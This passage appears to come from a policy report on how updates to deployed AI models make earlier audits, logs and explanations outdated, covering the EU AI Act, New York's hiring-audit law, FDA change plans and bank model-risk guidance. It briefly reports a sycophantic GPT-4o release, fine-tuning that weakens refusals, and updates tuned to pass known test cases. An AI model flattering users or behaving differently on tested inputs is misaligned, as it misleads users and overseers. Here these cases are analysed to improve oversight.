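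Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a mathematical version. The model's owner tells the auditor which class of models it may move to. The auditor measures a property of the current model and then identifies the members of that class that would preserve it. Their main example is statistical parity, which for the lender is

gap = | P(approval, given a man) − P(approval, given a woman) |

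If a model approves 62% of applicants in one group and 58% in another, the gap is 4 percentage points. An update that lowered the rates to 52% and 48% would keep the same gap, so the audit's finding on parity would still hold, even though at least one applicant in ten would get a different decision. The guarantee covers only the property the auditor chose, and only for applicants like those in the test data.

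Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can identify all the models that preserve the audited property in any finite class, but not in a class flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of decisions on any number of cases. The method also requires the owner to say in advance what kinds of model it might adopt, and a bank that rents a model cannot do this for the provider.

### Continuous monitoring and limited budgets

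Continuous monitoring lets people notice changes sooner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied the difficulties of this monitoring through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report a lack of trusted standards, poor visibility into models, and vendor releases that arrive faster than organisations can adapt their monitoring. The open questions they list include who should monitor and how often.

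The monitor can also change. Many companies use a second language model as a judge to score the first one's answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the judge may also be accessed through an API, and its provider may update it without notice. If the average score falls from 8 to 7, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. The paper proposes a second statistical check that only a change in the judge can affect. This check makes an alarm easier to interpret, but the company still has to rerun the relevant audit. *R-BED* likewise distinguishes continuous assurance from continuously rerunning every test.

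An organisation with thousands of components has to choose which to recheck, and past changes are a weak guide. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry of Model Context Protocol servers, which give AI agents access to outside tools, for 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and none of the new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically rechecking the whole registry. The study measured changes in the registry's short descriptions, not in the tools' behaviour or any model's weights, so its percentages don't measure how often models change.

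### Freezing the model

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence can become less relevant even when the system is technically unchanged, because the conditions around it change, as happens with data drift. A lender's January audit could therefore become less relevant even if it still describes the model in use.

Freezing the model also preserves its faults. If the January audit found that the model wrongly penalised some applicants, keeping it unchanged to preserve the evidence would make little sense. Ajarra and Basu make a related criticism of an earlier auditing scheme, which required an updated model to give the same answers on so many test cases that the owner could hardly change anything. It seems more sensible to allow urgent fixes immediately and require a test soon afterwards. The audit's coverage would fall for a few weeks, but the lender would know when the gap began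 and which decisions to review.

An API customer can only partly freeze a model. The customer can use a fixed snapshot, but the filters around it can still change, and the provider eventually retires the snapshot.

### When several companies hold the evidence

Suppose that the bank's mortgage chatbot depends on three companies, and that it starts giving unsuitable advice. Each company could have made a change that contributed to the problem, and each holds different evidence:

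| Company | Possible change | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | New weights | Training history and safety tests |
| Host | Lower numerical precision or a new filter | The version and settings it served |
| Bank | A new prompt or document search | Conversations, retrieved documents and approvals |

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of many hands. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that companies may accept responsibility only for the components they directly control and overlook harm elsewhere. Each of the three companies might have passed a test of its own part. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), on AI in hiring, argues that each party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a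 risk may arise only from the interaction of several companies' technologies, and no single company may know about it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that being the registered owner of a deployed system should not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. Facchini similarly holds the provider responsible for the model and for what its name refers to, and the organisation using the model responsible for relying on an audit that is valid only for a particular date.

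Under this approach, a provider that replaced the model without notice would bear most of the blame for the chatbot's advice. If it announced the replacement and the bank kept using its old test results, the bank would bear more. In both cases the bank should still be the one to respond to the customer, who has no relationship with the other two companies and cannot be expected to work out which of them made a mistake.

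Allocating responsibility by what each party knew could reward a bank for keeping poor records. A bank that never logged the model's version could say it didn't know the model had changed. It is fairer to judge the bank by what it could reasonably have known. Storing the model name returned with each answer and following the provider's announcements take almost no effort. Facchini recommends that organisations treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to audit again rather than a routine IT matter.

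Contracts can settle some of this in advance. The paper on hiring recommends that employers and vendors agree who will correct bias from the training data and who will correct bias from the employer's setup of the system. A small employer may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large provider. Even a good contract is hard to apply if nobody recorded whether the weights or the settings changed before the system began to discriminate.

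## What laws and standards require when a deployed model changes

Regulators usually write rules for a class of systems, such as hiring tools, while a log entry or an audit covers one version of one system. As Facchini argues, this difference does no harm while the version stays the same. Once the version changes, old records can mislead people. Whether the law prevents this depends on whether logs must name the model version, whether the change requires a new assessment, and whether the records and the old model are kept long enough for anyone to compare them.

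### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds `credit-scorer` for its own use is both.

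Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not formally cover the rules on conformity assessment (how a provider shows that its system meets the requirements), monitoring after sale, or explanations. But these rules build on the postponed ones and probably have little effect until those apply.

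If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender puts `credit-scorer` into service in November 2027 and never changes its design, the rules may never apply to it. This gives the lender a reason to leave the model alone, or to argue that retraining is not a change of design. The lender may also have to show that the design has not changed significantly since 2027, which requires a dated list of versions going back to a time when the Act did not yet require any logs.

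### What a log must contain and how long it lasts

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result, but they don't have to include the model version.

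The article arguably implies that log entries should identify the model version. If the model is recorded in every entry only as `credit-scorer`, entries from before and after a substantial modification look the same, so the log is little help in spotting the change. This reading seems sensible, but the article's wording does not require it.

The Act requires longer retention for technical documentation than for logs. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This documentation must include dated test reports and state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for at least six months. If an employer's system rejects a job applicant on 20 January 2028, the employer may delete the log entry in late July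 unless another law requires longer retention. If the applicant complains in September, the provider can still produce a description of every version, but the record of how the system handled the application may be gone.

Regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may set a longer retention period. None of these articles requires anyone to keep the old weights, so an exact replay depends on whether the provider's own policy is to keep them.

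Technical standards could fill in the missing detail. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC sent its draft standard for logging, Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to its members for comment in May 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that neither text was finished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. If that date holds, providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs to the standard.

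### When a change is substantial

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the paper's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the duty applies even if the same deployer keeps using the modified system.

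The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect has to be. The definition requires that compliance "is affected", but a passage in the Act's explanatory introduction, available as the European Commission's *Recital 128*, requires only that a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Any retraining may affect accuracy or fairness, so almost every unplanned update would count under the second wording. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

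CERRE works through the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds new data and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. More ordinary changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
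- The personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings page, with no new code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

Each of these could put an earlier bias audit out of date, and the Act does not clearly settle any of them. *Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, among other guidelines. CERRE recommends that they include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those EU regulators already use for medical software.

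### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning its changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so scheduled retraining can be exempt too.

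Suppose the lender's documentation provides for quarterly retraining on new repayment data, as long as the gap between men's and women's approval rates stays below 5 percentage points. If the March retraining raises the gap from January's 4 points to 4.5, the lender needs no new assessment. But the same retraining changed the January applicant's result from refusal to approval. The legal test is whether the new version still meets the requirements, so a lawful update can still cause audit drift by leaving many old records that no longer describe the model.

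CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make the plan, since a wide initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the lender would both write the plan and judge whether it was adequate. But on CERRE's reading, even planned changes have to stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment.

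Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates widens the approval gap by 0.4 points, no single update looks important, but the gap grows from 4 points to 8. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. The check would have to compare the current version with the one originally assessed, not the previous one.

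A planned update to one company's model can put another company's records out of date. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. The other two systems now receive scores that differ from those they were tested on, so their old test results may no longer hold. Their vendors may see no reason to retest them because their own software has not changed.

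### Suppliers and monitoring after sale

Article 25 covers changes by someone other than the original provider. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and must have it assessed. The same applies to a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The European Union's 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must then give the new one, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

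Under the EU AI Act, a supplier whose model is part of someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A bank could use this agreement to demand a dated notice of every model change, which would be firmer than the notice periods in documentation that providers can edit. But CERRE finds little guidance in the Act on how companies should tell each other about modifications. A small customer may therefore get only what the supplier offers.

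Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. A provider could do this by running a fixed reference set after every update, though the article does not prescribe a method. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, instead of the harmonised template originally planned.

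### Explaining a decision after the model has changed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

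The words "actually applied" matter if the model has changed. Suppose the lender's decisions are fully automated and the January applicant asks in September why the lender refused the loan. Under the January weights, the applicant would have been approved with debts at 36% of income instead of 40%. If the lender has kept only the retrained weights, it cannot explain the refusal, because the retrained model would have approved the loan. The court did not order companies to archive old models, but a lender that keeps neither the old model nor the explanation may be unable to tell the applicant why it refused.

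Article 86 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on most of the listed high-risk systems. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 can also apply when an employee confirms the system's result, as officer 17 did with application 4471, whereas the data protection rule in the Austrian case concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Neither rule guarantees that the explanation will help with a future application.

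### Three American approaches

Under the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool if more than a year has passed since the tool's last bias audit. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and keep both online until six months after it last uses the tool. If the vendor retrains the model a week after the audit, the published dates stay the same and the employer can rely on the audit for another 51 weeks. An applicant could argue that a completely rebuilt model is a new tool, but the rules do not define how much a model must change before it counts as new.

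The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining software that reads X-rays so that it works with another make of scanner. The second is a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the update, including criteria the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can release the new version without a new application. If the new version fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

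This resembles the EU's exception for planned changes, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the lender would approve its own. The American version therefore protects better against a plan so vague that it permits any change. Both leave the same gap in the records, because an authorised update can make an old test result inaccurate. A hospital still needs to know which version produced each reading.

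For banks, the best-known text is SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Nagaraj argues that such guidance assumes the model in use is the one the bank validated. This is a little harsh on SR 11-7, in which the agencies told banks to validate material changes, review each model at least once a year and ensure that all code changes were logged. The criticism applies better to models that change their own weights, since nobody decides on each change or submits it for validation. SR 11-7 also defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which clearly covers a credit score but poorly fits a chatbot's written mortgage advice.

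| Regime | Must logs name the version? | Does a change require a new assessment? | How long must records last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly, though the documentation must | Yes, if it is unplanned and substantial | Logs at least 6 months, documentation 10 years |
| EU ruling on credit decisions | No, but the explanation must fit the procedure used | No | No period set |
| New York City | No | No, only the yearly audit | Audit summary until 6 months after last use |
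| FDA change plans | Not for each result | Yes, for significant changes outside the plan | Quality records for the device's lifetime, at least 2 years |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | No, but changes to code should be logged | Yes, if material | No period set |

None of the five expressly requires an organisation to keep old weights in a form that someone can run.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall criticise terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" because regulators rarely tie them to a measurable change in behaviour. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a poor measure of behavioural change. Cao and colleagues found that light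 fine-tuning on ordinary data, which uses a minute fraction of the original computing power, can sharply weaken a model's refusals. Adding a safety filter also changes how a system behaves, and may require no training of the model.

The two propose three triggers instead, each starting a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of who counts as the provider |
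| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | An update to the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool or similar part | A logged disclosure within a fixed time |

The safety classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 would have set off the component trigger, whatever its effect. It might also have set off the capability trigger, since it was meant to make the system refuse more requests. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025 probably would have set off the drift trigger if the prompts had included users looking for reassurance, but it might not have if they were all mathematics questions.

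Abraham and Bucknall present their thresholds as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most. They acknowledge that providers may optimise for the test set while the model changes elsewhere. The lender could do this without cheating, by trying several updates and releasing the one that least changed the results on the known test cases. If all of those cases had debts at 20% of income, the March update would have passed unnoticed.

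As a partial remedy, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones. New questions would have no earlier answers for comparison, so someone would have to run them on the old version too, which is another reason to keep its weights. Outsiders would also need permission to test, so they propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, possibly on condition that the testers disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

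### Fixed dates, announced changes and measured changes

Facchini proposes tying re-audits to changes in the model rather than to a fixed schedule. Providers would have to announce such changes, and every API response would identify the model version that produced it. An employer in New York would then commission a new audit when its vendor replaced the model, even if the old audit was valid for another ten months.

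Requiring a re-audit after a known change is clearly better than setting a yearly date when the change is announced. It fails when nobody announces the change, as seems to have happened with `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. Only a scheduled test or continuous measurement would have caught that change. Facchini caught it by repeating the audit after a year, much as New York's law would have required.

Audit triggers based on measured behaviour can detect unannounced changes, but only if those changes affect the model's behaviour on the inputs tested. They can also avoid an unnecessary audit when the weights change but the decisions do not, whereas a rule based on announced changes would require one.

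The methods work best together. An announcement or a measured shift would trigger an early audit, and a fixed date would limit the time between audits. In 2011, SR 11-7 combined validation after material changes with a review at least once a year. It did not need a numerical threshold, because the bank's own validators were expected to judge which changes were material. That judgment is harder for a bank that rents its model and may not know what has changed.

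### The case against stricter triggers

The most obvious objection is cost. CERRE warns that if too many updates count as substantial, companies will put off improving their systems to avoid more compliance work. A lender might keep an outdated model that wrongly refuses good applicants because a better one would need a new assessment. Under EU product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, which reduces the burden somewhat. But the company first has to establish which aspects are unaffected, and this is difficult because training a model on one subject can alter its behaviour on others.

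Frequent updates would also trigger many pointless reassessments. For a high-risk system updated as often as Cursor's Composer at its fastest, a statistical test with a 1% false-alarm rate would give around 18 false alarms a year, even if no version behaved differently from the last. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. People who receive many trivial alerts may also stop reading them carefully.

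The most serious objection is that a trigger can delay a safety fix. CERRE notes that a change can count as a substantial modification whether it makes a system more or less risky. The proposed capability trigger would likewise apply to a significant rise or fall in refusals. If re-evaluation had to come before release, users would stay exposed to a known fault while the tests ran. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, waiting even a week would have done more harm than good.

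This is a good argument against requiring approval before every change, but a weak one against requiring disclosure. Under the component trigger, OpenAI could have changed the prompt at once and reported it within the permitted time. An urgent fix could go live before the full tests, which would be due by a set date. The provider would need to keep the previous version until then so that testers could compare the two.

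Strict triggers may also encourage companies to hide changes. Nagaraj points out that a company that must halt its model for revalidation whenever it reports a material change has an incentive to let the model change without reporting it. This incentive grows as the consequences of reporting become more expensive. It would be weaker if companies disclosed every change through a low-cost, automatic process and only larger changes required full reassessment. A regulator would still need some independent testing, because a company could describe a large change as a small one to avoid an expensive reassessment.
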